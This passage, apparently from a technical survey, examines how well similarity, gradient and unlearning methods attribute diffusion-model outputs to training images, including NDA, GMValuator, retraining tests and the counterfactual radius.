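Researchers disagree about whether locality comes from the network's design. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so a network might learn to rely on nearby pixels even if its design allowed it to use distant ones. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's constraints with a locality pattern calculated from the training data.

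*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) argues that neither data statistics nor locality is enough. It examines U-Nets, a common type of convolutional network, whose designers can choose the number of channels, how to treat image edges and the number of downsampling steps. It concludes that the architecture strongly influences what a model generates.

The square patch is also only an approximation, because it weights every pixel inside the square equally and ignores every pixel outside it. When Niedoba and colleagues instead used weights fitted to a trained network, the error fell for all three patch formulas they tested.

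### Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, turned the patch weights into attribution scores. Their method, NDA, needs only the generated image and the training set:

1. Add noise to the generated image, at one of five levels ($t$ = 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 on a scale that goes up to 1,000).
2. Cut out the patch around each pixel, filling in zeros where it extends past the edge.
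3. Compare this patch with every patch of the same size in the training set, and compute the weights $w_u$.
4. Reduce all the patches to half their resolution and compute a second set of weights $\hat w_u$. Mix the two sets.
5. For each training image, keep the 100 patches with the largest weights and add up those weights.
6. Add up the results over all pixels of the generated image.
7. Repeat for the other noise levels and take the average.

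In symbols, the attribution score of training image $x_i$ for generated image $\hat x$ is

$$\tau(\hat x,x_i)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\;\sum_{\ell}\;\sum_{u\in P_k(\ell,x_i)}\bigl[\gamma_t\,w_u+(1-\gamma_t)\,\hat w_u\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of noise levels, $P_k(\ell,x_i)$ contains the $k=100$ best patches from $x_i$ for pixel $\ell$, and $\gamma_t$ sets the mixture of the two resolutions. The lower resolution is there to capture larger structures that a small patch of full-resolution pixels would miss.

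Here the cut-off $k$ limits the number of patches from each training item, not the number of items as in GMValuator, so every item can receive some credit.

NDA also divides a fixed amount of credit. Before the cut-off, the weights at each pixel add up to 1, so the total credit for a 32 × 32 image is 1,024 at each noise level. A patch of plain blue sky has close matches in thousands of training pictures, so each picture receives very little credit. If a generated harbour scene contains the unusual red lantern room of the photographer's lighthouse, her picture could receive most of the credit for those pixels. NDA can also mark the patches that received credit, so a user can check them by eye.

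The number of comparisons is large. A set of 5,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels has about 5.1 million patches, and comparing each with the 1,024 patches of one output takes about 5.2 billion comparisons per noise level. To save memory, Zhao and colleagues expand the squared distance:

$$\lVert a-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2-2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(a\cdot u)+\bar\alpha_t\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

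The program uses the generated patch $a$ as a convolution filter to compute the products $a\cdot u$ for every position in a training image in one pass. This avoids storing the overlapping patches separately, which would take 441 times as much memory as the images for patches of 21 × 21 pixels.

NDA scores cannot be negative, because they are sums of exponentials. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless show the lowest-scoring images for some outputs and call them "opponents", a term for training items that work against an output. A low NDA score means only that an image has few patches similar to the output's. Like GMValuator, NDA cannot distinguish a harmful training item from an irrelevant one.

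#### Patch size and noise level

Zhao and colleagues chose the settings by checking how well the scores predicted the results of retraining the model on random halves of the training set. For CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 small photographs of cars and horses, they tried patch widths up to 21 pixels, and the table gives the best ones.

| Noise level $t$ | Full resolution | Half resolution |
|---|---|---|
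| 100 | 5 | 8 |
| 200 | 7 | 8 |
| 300 | 9 | 10 |
| 400 and 500 | 21 | 21 |

For CelebA faces, the best patch widths similarly rose from between 5 and 9 at low noise to 11 or 13 at medium noise. From $t=600$ upwards, no patch size worked well. Mixing the two resolutions helped, particularly at low noise when full resolution had three quarters of the weight.

These results are the best evidence that the patch theory is relevant to contribution. Kamb and Ganguli found that trained networks use smaller patches as the noise falls. Zhao and colleagues asked a different question, which patches best predict what happens when training images are missing, and found the same pattern. NDA also predicted the effects of retraining better than CLIP similarity did.

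However, NDA is not fully independent of the model. The tests that guided its settings required retraining 192 models for each dataset, three on each of 64 random halves of the training set. Someone without access to the model can copy the published settings but can't check whether they suit a different dataset or larger images.

NDA also departs from the theory in several ways. It adds fresh noise to the finished image, whereas the theory describes the noisy pictures that the model passed through. It leaves out the highest noise levels, at which a diffusion model settles the overall layout, so the score may miss a contribution to composition. The tested models have a standard design with attention layers, for which the patch formula is less accurate. Finally, NDA uses patches from anywhere in the image, but Kamb and Ganguli found that for faces, patches from the same position predicted a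 U-Net's outputs better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

### An unused near-twin

Suppose the photographer took two pictures of a lighthouse one second apart. Picture A is in the training set, but picture B has never left her hard drive, so it contributed nothing to the model. If she includes B in the comparison, it will still receive almost the same score as A.

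If the distance measure obeys the triangle inequality, as Euclidean distance does, and A and B are 0.02 apart, their distances from any output differ by at most 0.02. When both are among the top-k neighbours, their GMValuator scores therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.02}$, or about 2%. NDA has the same limitation because it also compares only the contents of the pictures.

In normal use, both methods search only the training set, so B would not appear in the results. The user must therefore know which pictures the developer used, and can't work this out from the score. Yang and colleagues' comparison of used and unused aeroplanes doesn't settle the matter, because the two groups looked too different to contain many near-twins of each other.

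The scores also respond too little when B does enter the training set. A's leave-one-out contribution may drop to nearly zero, because B can replace it. Suppose A is 0.2 from the output, the output's other 29 neighbours are all 0.5 away, and B takes the place of one of them. A's share of the credit then falls only from 4.45% to 4.40%.

### One score for every model

GMValuator and NDA compute a generated image's attribution scores from only that image and the training set. If two models trained on the same pictures produce the same image, each method therefore gives it the same scores for both models, even if they learned from the pictures differently. For example, one model may have trained long enough to memorise some of the pictures, while the other stopped early. The total data values may still differ if the two models tend to produce different images.

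Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that NDA's result is a principled guess about how the training data might have influenced an image, assuming that some model trained on that data produced it. They compare NDA to how people judge where a picture's ideas came from, which works whether a network or a human artist made the picture. They write that such attribution rests on "perceived similarity rather than parametric causality".

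But they also write that the scores stay consistent across a variety of architectures and training regimes, and they infer from this the stronger claim that generalisation has a shared structure that doesn't depend on any particular model. If so, one set of scores could be roughly right for many models.

Testing this claim requires checking whether the measured effects of removing data agree from one model to another. The consistency of NDA's scores cannot support it, because NDA never uses a model and its scores would agree in any case. The tests that Zhao and colleagues report use one basic network design, with about 36 million parameters for the small photographs and 119 million for faces, so they don't compare different designs on the same data.

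Other research gives the claim some support. Niedoba and colleagues describe a body of work on seed consistency, the tendency of separately trained diffusion models to turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. This tendency holds across many architectures, training procedures and methods of generation. However, *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* found that design choices have a strong effect. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adds that the architecture determines only the range of functions a network can learn, while the training procedure selects one of them. A direct test would be to remove the same pictures from the training sets of two models with different architectures, retrain both and compare how their outputs change.

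### Models trained on separate halves

Seed consistency even extends to models that have no training pictures in common. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, divided CelebA into non-overlapping sets of equal size, after removing near-duplicates. They trained one network on each set, gave both networks the same starting noise and repeated the experiment with sets of different sizes:

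| Faces in each set | What the two models produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training pictures |
| 1,000 | Pictures similar to a training picture, distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical pictures, unlike any in either training set |

The faces were 80 × 80 pixels. The researchers saw the same agreement for bedrooms at 32 × 32 pixels, with 20,000 pictures in each set. The agreement was not perfect even with 100,000 faces per set. In one example, the two models followed the same path for about half of the generation process and then produced different faces.

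Suppose the photographer's self-portraits are in one of the two large sets. Both models produce the same face, but only one was trained on her pictures. GMValuator would give full credit to the nearest pictures in whichever set it searches. Yet replacing all 100,000 training pictures hardly changed the output, so no particular picture in either set was necessary for it.

The data still matter as a whole. In this experiment, the researchers replaced each set with a similar one instead of just removing pictures. If they had removed every face with glasses from one set, the model trained on it would probably have stopped drawing glasses. A similarity score might help find such a group, but the experiment shows that a high score for one member is weak evidence that the output depended on that member.

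Resemblance indicates contribution much better when training sets are very small. Each model then reproduces its own training pictures, and its output would be different without the nearest one. Resemblance is therefore most informative for models that memorise, and becomes less informative as training sets grow.

#### What the two models share

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation. They trained models on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, using both a convolutional network and a transformer, a design based on attention. Starting from the same noise, the outputs were closer to each other than to their nearest training pictures. A much simpler formula predicted a good part of them:

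$$\hat x=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}\,(\Sigma+\sigma_T^2 I)^{-1/2}\,(x_T-\mu),$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise, $\sigma_T^2$ is its variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training set enters only through its average picture $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how pixels vary together. These are almost the same for two large random samples of faces. When the researchers deliberately chose sets with different averages or covariances, the models agreed much less.

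This formula gives a clear case in which resemblance is the wrong measure. Removing picture $x_i$ from a set of $n$ changes the average by

$$\frac{\mu-x_i}{n-1}.$$

The picture that changes the average most is therefore the one farthest from it, whether or not it looks like the output. Each picture also changes the covariance, and that change also depends on how the picture differs from the average. Real networks learn much more than averages and covariances, but for whatever they do learn this way, an unusual picture can matter more than one that closely resembles the output.

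Particular training pictures may influence fine details, such as skin texture or the edge of a lantern room, more than the overall composition. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) tested two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA faces by giving them the same slightly noisy pictures. Their results diverged, even though such models agree when they start from almost pure noise. Wang and colleagues also find that fine details take more training pictures to learn correctly. A stronger influence on fine details would fit NDA's results too, since its scores predicted the effects of retraining best at low and medium noise and poorly at high noise.

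## Testing the score by retraining the model

The direct way to test whether high-scoring training items contributed to an output is to retrain the model without them. Removing one item at a time would require training too many models, and removing a single picture rarely makes a visible difference. Researchers therefore either remove many high-scoring items at once, in the leave-K-out test, or train models on random subsets and check whether the scores predict how those models differ, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

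### The leave-K-out test

Wang and colleagues used the following version to evaluate attribution by unlearning:

1. Generate an image with the original model, and record the prompt and the starting noise.
2. Remove the $K$ training items with the highest attribution scores for that image.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining items.
4. Measure how much worse the new model represents the original image.

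Step 4 can use the training loss $L$, the squared error of the noise prediction. Write $\hat x$ for the generated image, $\theta$ for the original model's parameters and $\theta_{-K}$ for the new model's. The change in loss is

$$\Delta L = L(\hat x;\theta_{-K})-L(\hat x;\theta).$$

The larger the rise, the more the removed items helped the model represent the image. Another test is to give the new model the same prompt and starting noise and compare its image with the original.

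This comparison depends on seed consistency, which means that separately trained models turn the same noise into similar images. Without it, every new model would seem to have lost the original image. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing up to 40% of the training pictures at random, training new models and generating images from the same noise as before. The images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, most had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the original of between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means identical. When they instead removed pictures chosen by their own attribution method, the values ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9.

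Seed consistency is not perfect, so the test needs a control that removes the same number of items at random. Only the change beyond that seen in the control counts as evidence for the scores.

### The linear datamodeling score

To compute the LDS, one draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, often half of it each time, and trains a model on each. Let $F_m$ be how well model $m$ fits the generated image, for example the negative of its loss. The prediction for model $m$ is the sum of the attribution scores $\tau$ of the items it trained on:

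$$g_m=\sum_{x_i\in S_m}\tau(\hat x,x_i),\qquad \mathrm{LDS}=\rho\bigl((F_1,\dots,F_M),(g_1,\dots,g_M)\bigr).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues use the loss itself in place of $F_m$, which requires reversing a sign because helpful items lower the loss.

Suppose four training items have scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and someone trains four models on two items each:

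| Items used | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured loss | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0.65 | 2 | 0.13 | 3 |
| $x_2, x_4$ | 0.35 | 3 | 0.12 | 2 |
| $x_3, x_4$ | 0.20 | 4 | 0.16 | 4 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so the LDS is $1-\frac{6\times2}{4(4^2-1)}=0.8$, or 80%. The LDS is much lower in real experiments. Randomness in training also changes the loss, so even perfect scores would not reach an LDS of 100%.

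The LDS can use the same retrained models for every generated image and every attribution method, whereas a strict leave-K-out test needs a new model for each combination of the two. But the LDS adds up scores, which assumes that an item has the same effect whichever other items are present. If a model has learned from one of two near-identical lighthouse pictures, the second adds little, but the sum counts both in full. Wang and colleagues decided against the LDS because they considered this assumption false for their own method and for feature matching, the family that includes CLIP similarity.

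Zhang, Yang and colleagues raise a related problem with common subjects in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (2026). A random half of a training set with 3,000 lighthouses still contains about 1,500, which may be enough for a model to learn to draw one. The loss then hardly varies between subsets, so the LDS can miss the lighthouses' contribution as a group.

### Gradient-based methods

The retraining studies compare similarity scores with methods that use the trained model. Many of these methods are based on gradients and calculate something like

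$$g(\hat x)^{\top}G^{-1}g(x_i),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of some number computed from the network's output on a noisy version of $x$. The matrix $G$ is the average of $g\,g^{\top}$ over the training set, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that many training pictures share. The result is also a kind of similarity, but it compares how two pictures would change the model's parameters instead of how they look.

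D-TRAK takes the gradient of the squared size of the network's output. Wang and colleagues say that this works unexpectedly well and that nobody has a good theoretical explanation for it. DAS uses the denoising loss and scales the gradients to equal length at each noise level. Both methods save memory by randomly projecting each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers.

Liu and colleagues derived TID from their definition of leave-one-out, the change in the model's denoising behaviour around an output. TID uses the sum of the network's outputs and replaces the random projection with an approximation of $G$ for each layer. It also adds exactly the same noise to the generated image and to every training picture. When Liu and colleagues used different noise for each picture, TID did 9% worse in their retraining test on CIFAR-10. The formula squares the product of gradients, so TID scores,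 like similarity scores, are never negative. They estimate how much the model's behaviour would change without an item, but not whether the item helped or harmed.

### Unlearning-based methods

Wang and colleagues make the model unlearn the generated image and check which training pictures it unlearns as well, instead of removing each training picture in turn. They adjust the parameters to raise the loss on the generated image, with a penalty for changing parameters that matter for the training set. A training picture's attribution score is the resulting rise in its loss. This takes one unlearning run per generated image, followed by a pass through the whole training set. Without the penalty, the pictures that the method selected mattered no more than random ones.

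MUCS, the method of Serrà and colleagues, replaces the penalty with continued training on real pictures. It stops once the model fits the generated image almost as badly as an untrained network would. If a training picture's loss was $L_1$ before unlearning and is $L_2$ afterwards, its score is essentially the average of

$$\frac{L_2-L_1}{L_2+L_1}$$

over 100 noisy versions of the picture. Both losses in each pair use the same noise. Using different noise reduced performance by 19% on MS-COCO, a collection of about 118,000 captioned photographs.

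Making a model forget an output may worsen its fit to a training picture even if removing that picture would leave the output unchanged. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning does not show that the training picture affected the output, although earlier experiments found that the effects of forgetting the output and removing the picture are correlated. Unlearning scores therefore need a retraining test as much as similarity scores do.

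### An early comparison on MS-COCO

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran a strict leave-K-out test on 110 images generated by a model trained on MS-COCO. For each image and each method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-scoring photographs and trained a new model. Testing twelve methods this way requires 3,960 models, plus 30 for the random controls.

| Photographs removed by | Loss rise, K = 500 (×10⁻³) | Loss rise, K = 4,000 (×10⁻³) | Pixel error, K = 4,000 (×10⁻²) | CLIP similarity, K = 4,000 |
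|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| Pixel similarity | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of captions | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 4.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| DINO | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 0.64 |

The last two columns compare the new image with the original, so a higher pixel error or a lower CLIP similarity means a bigger change.

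Removing photographs at random raised the loss by 3.5 however many were removed, so that much of each method's increase comes from retraining itself. With 4,000 photographs removed, the increase beyond this control was 2.9 for CLIP, 4.6 for DINO and 6.3 for unlearning, the best method. DINO and CLIP don't use the generator, but DINO had nearly three quarters of unlearning's effect and CLIP almost half. Pixel similarity had very little effect. DINO also did better than TRAK, the gradient method from which D-TRAK was developed. Including the control's 3.5, the loss rose by 8.1 for DINO and 7.1 for TRAK.

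The test also included the embeddings tuned on customized models. The benefit of this tuning had been doubtful, and here it raised CLIP's result from 6.4 to 6.9 and left DINO's at 8.1. What the embeddings learned from single exemplars therefore hardly carried over to ordinary training.

D-TRAK and unlearning were too close to separate by loss, with standard errors of about 0.3 each. D-TRAK changed the pixels of the generated images considerably more, but DINO, D-TRAK and unlearning were almost equal by CLIP similarity. The order of the methods therefore depended on the measure used.

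### Predicting the effect of random subsets

Zhao and colleagues used the LDS, with 64 random halves of the training set, to compare their patch-based similarity method, NDA, with CLIP and with gradient methods. The table gives the results, in per cent, for 1,000 generated images from each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Raw pixels | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
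| TRAK | 5.8 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| NDA | 15.9 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| D-TRAK | 18.8 | 11.1 | 16.8 |

CLIP did worse than raw pixels on all three datasets. NDA did much better than either and came fairly close to D-TRAK, which needs the model's gradients. CLIP's poor result therefore doesn't show that every comparison of image content will fail. However, Zhao and colleagues had chosen NDA's patch sizes by maximising the LDS on real held-out pictures, which gave it an advantage. All the figures are low in absolute terms, and even D-TRAK's predictions were only weakly related to the measured losses.

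Scores were higher on real held-out pictures than on generated ones. For example, CLIP scored 10.9% on held-out CelebA faces and 3.0% on generated ones. On each of the three datasets, CLIP's score was at least 50% lower on generated pictures than on real ones, while NDA's was 18% to 37% lower. A similarity measure that works on held-out photographs may therefore work much less well on a model's outputs.

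Zhao and colleagues also ran a leave-K-out test on CIFAR-2 and CelebA. For each of 60 generated images, they removed 1,000 training pictures, which is a fifth of the CIFAR-2 training set, and retrained the model. The median pixel distance between the images generated before and after retraining was 8.4 for NDA, 7.7 for D-TRAK and 6.7 for CLIP on CIFAR-2, and 14.4, 13.2 and 10.3 on CelebA. NDA's removals therefore changed the images most by pixel distance, although D-TRAK had the higher LDS. By CLIP similarity, D-TRAK's removals changed the images very slightly more than NDA's.

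### A comparison on three datasets

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested TID against five of the other methods on CIFAR-10, MS-COCO and ArtBench-10, a collection of about 50,000 artworks in ten styles. To train fewer models, they tested 20 generated images at once. Each method selected the top 2% of the training set for each image. They then removed all the pictures a method had selected and trained one new model on the rest. They repeated this six times for each method and dataset, with a new original model and new images each time.

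They measured the similarity between each original image and its new version with SSIM, LPIPS, and the cosine similarity of SSCD and of CLIP embeddings. They compared each method with random removal using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If each of the method's 20 new images is paired with each of the 20 from the random control, the AUC is the share of these 400 pairs in which the method's image is less similar to its original than the control's image is to its own. A value of 0.5 means that the method did no better than random removal, and 1 means that it changed the images more in every pair. The table gives the average over the four measures.

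| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Both similarity methods beat random removal on every dataset, but they did much worse than the best methods on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10. On ArtBench-10, removing the pictures chosen by CLIP lowered the average similarity to the original images by 4%, compared with 2–3% for random removal and 19% for TID.

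On MS-COCO, DINO was about level with DAS and MUCS, and the difference between DINO and TID was less than twice its standard error. The variety of subjects in MS-COCO may explain this. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 pictures, so removing the 1,000 most similar cars leaves thousands of others. In MS-COCO, the top 2% may include most of the pictures of an unusual subject. DAS, MUCS and TID also had their lowest results on MS-COCO, which accounts for part of the narrower gap.

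Serrà and colleagues had found the same pattern with the same design. On MS-COCO, they measured AUCs of 0.72 for CLIP and DINO, 0.71 for D-TRAK and DAS, and 0.76 for MUCS. The two studies are not fully independent. They share three authors, and Liu and colleagues used the code released with MUCS.

Similarity was much quicker to compute. In the tests by Serrà and colleagues, scoring all of MS-COCO for one generated image took 12 seconds with DINO, 57 minutes with MUCS and nearly two hours with DAS. When they combined the rankings from CLIP, DINO and caption similarity, the result scored 0.755 on MS-COCO, practically the same as MUCS, but only 0.61 on CIFAR-10, where MUCS scored 0.90.

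#### Reasons for caution about the rankings

The unlearning method of Wang and colleagues did best in their own test but scored only between 0.51 and 0.55 when Serrà and colleagues reimplemented it. It selected many of the same training pictures for different generated images. Its lists overlapped by 26% to 40% on average, compared with 2% for random lists. The later study also used a different model, trained on CIFAR-10, which has no text prompts, while the original method updates the layers that connect an image to its prompt. A method's ranking in these tables therefore depends partly on who implemented it and for which model.

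The two later studies may also understate how well similarity works, because they used the newer DINOv2, which they call "DINO", and did not test the original. In the 2024 comparison, the original DINO raised the loss by 8.1, while DINOv2 raised it by 6.3, about the same as CLIP.

Another possible problem is that the methods removed different numbers of pictures in total. Twenty random lists, each containing 2% of the training set, overlap a little and together cover about 33% of it. CLIP's lists overlapped more, so on ArtBench-10 they covered only 21%, compared with 29% for TID. Liu and colleagues explain that CLIP and DINO tend to retrieve visually central pictures, the hubs that also distort counts of nearest neighbours. Removing more pictures makes the test easier to pass. With a faster version of TID on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.78 with 1% removed per image to 0.94 with 5%.

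This cannot explain the whole gap, however. On CIFAR-10, DINO and DAS removed almost the same number of pictures (13,728 and 13,758), but DINO scored 0.63 and DAS 0.76.

### How the measure of change affects the result

The strong showing of similarity on MS-COCO depends heavily on one of the four measures. The table below separates CLIP from the other three.

| Method | Average AUC by SSIM, SSCD and LPIPS | AUC by CLIP |
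|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| DINO | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| D-TRAK | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| DAS | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MUCS | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| TID | 0.78 | 0.79 |

DINO and CLIP take the first two places by CLIP similarity and the last two by the other measures. This is probably because removing the pictures with the most similar CLIP embeddings removes their subject from the training set, so the new image tends to differ in the respect that CLIP measures. DINO is a different network, but it also retrieves pictures with similar subjects.

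NDA may have had a similar advantage in the test by Zhao and colleagues, because it compares pixels and ranked first when they measured the change in pixels.

Any of these measures can be reasonable, depending on the question. CLIP is a reasonable choice if the photographer wants to know whether a harbour scene would still contain a lighthouse had the model been trained without her pictures, while SSIM is more relevant if she wants to know whether the composition would be the same. But a test is more convincing if the measure of change has little in common with the attribution method.

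#### Comparing with a random choice from the same class

A similarity method can also beat random removal just by choosing pictures of the right kind. Serrà and colleagues included a method that ranks training pictures only by the label or caption the model receives. On ArtBench-10 that is the style label, so the method picks at random from pictures of the same style. It reached an AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for DINO, 0.65 for CLIP and 0.84 for MUCS. Most of DINO's small advantage over chance could therefore come from choosing the right style rather than from identifying which pictures contributed.

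For a generated skateboarder, every method that Liu and colleagues tested put skateboarding scenes at the top, so looking at the highest-ranked pictures does not help to tell the methods apart. The results differed because the researchers removed whole lists of 1,000 pictures or more, and the lists had much less in common further down. In the earlier study, the top 2% by CLIP and by MUCS shared only 20% of their pictures on ArtBench-10, though this is still ten times the overlap expected by chance.

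### From a set to a single item

The leave-K-out test shows whether a set of training items mattered, but gives much less information about each item in the set. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring pictures for a harbour scene include the photographer's 50 lighthouse pictures. If the scene changes after all 2,000 are removed and the model is retrained, the other 1,950 may be responsible. Testing the effect of her pictures would require removing only those 50, or comparing the result of removing all 2,000 with the result of removing only the other 1,950.

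Two near-duplicate images receive nearly the same similarity score, so they usually enter or leave the top $K$ together. If removing both changes the output, the method does well in the test even if neither image mattered on its own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method and the ones they compared it with score images individually, and that such scores can miss interactions within groups.

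The test also ignores the size of the scores, because it depends only on which items are in the top $K$. Reversing the order of the 2,000 pictures or giving them all the same score would produce the same result. The test therefore cannot show whether GMValuator's $\exp(-d)$ divides the credit correctly. The LDS uses the size of the scores, but it assumes that they can be added up.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of removing a whole group of works. They trained models on artworks in two styles, ukiyo-e and post-impressionism, then removed either all the works in one style or the same number at random. Compared with random removal, removing a style raised the loss on held-out works in that style more than on those in the other style, by 0.0013 for ukiyo-e and 0.0015 for post-impressionism. A good style descriptor such as CSD could probably have found these groups, so similarity can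 indicate what a group contributes even where it is a poor guide to what one painting contributes.

### What this means for GMValuator

The retraining studies described here do not include GMValuator. Lu and colleagues compared it with their own method, but for crediting whole contributors rather than single items. The closest evidence for single items is the performance of CLIP, which GMValuator uses to choose its shortlist. Those results suggest that GMValuator's scores would beat random removal but could be well behind gradient or unlearning methods, depending on the dataset. Re-ranking the shortlist with DreamSim might improve the scores, but re-ranking by pixel distance probably would not, because pixel similarity achieved little on MS-COCO.

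GMValuator is hard to test because of its cut-off. With $k=30$, only 30 training items score above zero for each output, while the tests removed at least 500. On MS-COCO, removing the 500 photographs most similar by CLIP raised the loss by only 0.0007 more than random removal did, so the effect of removing 30 would probably be too small to detect. The cut-off also causes a problem for the LDS. A random half of the training set contains about 15 of the 30 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the prediction depends almost entirely on that count. Ranking the rest of the training set by embedding distance would avoid both problems, but the test would then be of an extended version of the score.

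A data value also adds up scores over many outputs, and the studies above did not test such totals. The pictures with the highest totals are likely to be the ones that appear in many lists. On ArtBench-10, CLIP's 20 lists had nearly 20,000 places but only 10,349 different pictures, so the average selected picture appeared almost twice. Whether pictures that appear often contribute more to the model, or are merely close to the average of the collection, is something retraining could settle. Someone who can train the model could proceed as follows:

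1. Compute data values from a large batch of outputs, and save the starting noise and prompts of a second batch.
2. Remove the 2% of training items with the highest values and train a new model.
3. Train two control models, one without the same number of random items and one without random items from the same classes, in the same proportions.
4. Generate the second batch again with each new model, and measure the change with at least two measures unrelated to the embedding used for scoring.
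5. Repeat with several random seeds, since a single new model may differ from the original by chance.

If the high-value pictures change the outputs more than random pictures do, but no more than other pictures from the same classes, the data values show which kinds of picture mattered but not which individual pictures did.

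## Scoring data for large image models

The largest training set in the retraining tests above had about 118,000 pictures, while commercial image generators can be trained on billions. Searching collections of that size is feasible. In their work on customized models, Wang and colleagues searched all of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web pictures, for the closest matches to images from Stable Diffusion. The embeddings for a set that large take about 26 gigabytes when compressed to 64 bytes each.

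Faster computers do not solve the other problems. Someone who doesn't know which pictures a developer used can only search a substitute collection. Near-duplicates remain interchangeable. In a very large training set, removing one picture may have no measurable effect on an output, even if someone could retrain the model as often as they liked. This dilution is the hardest problem for a score meant to measure the value of a single picture.

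### Removing an item without retraining

Measuring dilution requires knowing how an output would change without each item in turn, which normally means training one new model per item. In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) avoid this by training an ensemble of diffusion models on different but overlapping parts of the data. Each denoising step uses the average of the models' noise predictions. To remove an item's influence, they drop the models trained on it and regenerate the image from the same starting noise with the rest.

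Dropping those models must not remove all trace of another item as well. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, ensure this by giving each item a codeword with one digit per model, where 1 means that the model trains on the item. All codewords are different but contain the same number of 1s. Four models with two 1s per codeword have room for six photographers:

| Photographer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
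|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing A means dropping models 1 and 2. Each of the other five photographers still has a 1 under model 3 or model 4. This always works, because dropping A's models would remove all of another photographer's models only if the two had the same codeword.

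The number of available codewords grows quickly with the number of models. With 22 models and eleven 1s per codeword, there are $\binom{22}{11}=705{,}432$ codewords, so an ensemble of 22 models can replace the 50,000 retrained models that a leave-one-out test on CIFAR-10 would need. However, removing an item also removes about half the ensemble, so part of any change in the image may come from having fewer models. A small change is therefore stronger evidence that an item had little influence than a large change is that it had a lot.

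### How the effect of one item shrinks

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measure the largest change that removing any one unit of training data can make to a generated image $y$. They call it the counterfactual radius:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i}).$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the image regenerated without unit $i$. A unit can be one picture, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. If the radius is close to zero, no single unit was necessary for the image.

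Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures from seven collections, the average radius fell roughly as a power of the number of training pictures. The fit was good for pixel distance ($R^2=0.85$) and looser for distance between CLIP-type embeddings ($R^2=0.59$). The radius also fell when the units were people or artists.

To check that the ensembles had not caused this result, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary models on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out each digit in turn. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. They also tested whether the radius shrinks only because one digit is a smaller share of a larger set. They divided the digits into 96 groups, so that removing a group always removed about 1% of the data. The radius still fell as the set grew from 256 to 8,192 digits.

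They conjecture that the explanation is redundancy, meaning that the features a model needs occur in many training pictures, so the remaining pictures can teach what the missing ones would have taught. If so, removing duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute, although it reduces copying.

The results for artists are relevant to the photographer because her share of the training set, 50 pictures in 100,000, is similar to the average artist's. The larger art collection had 50,000 works by 2,108 artists, so the average artist supplied about one work in 2,100. The model trained on that collection generated one landscape whose closest training picture was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Without any of Jones's works, the ensemble generated almost the same landscape.

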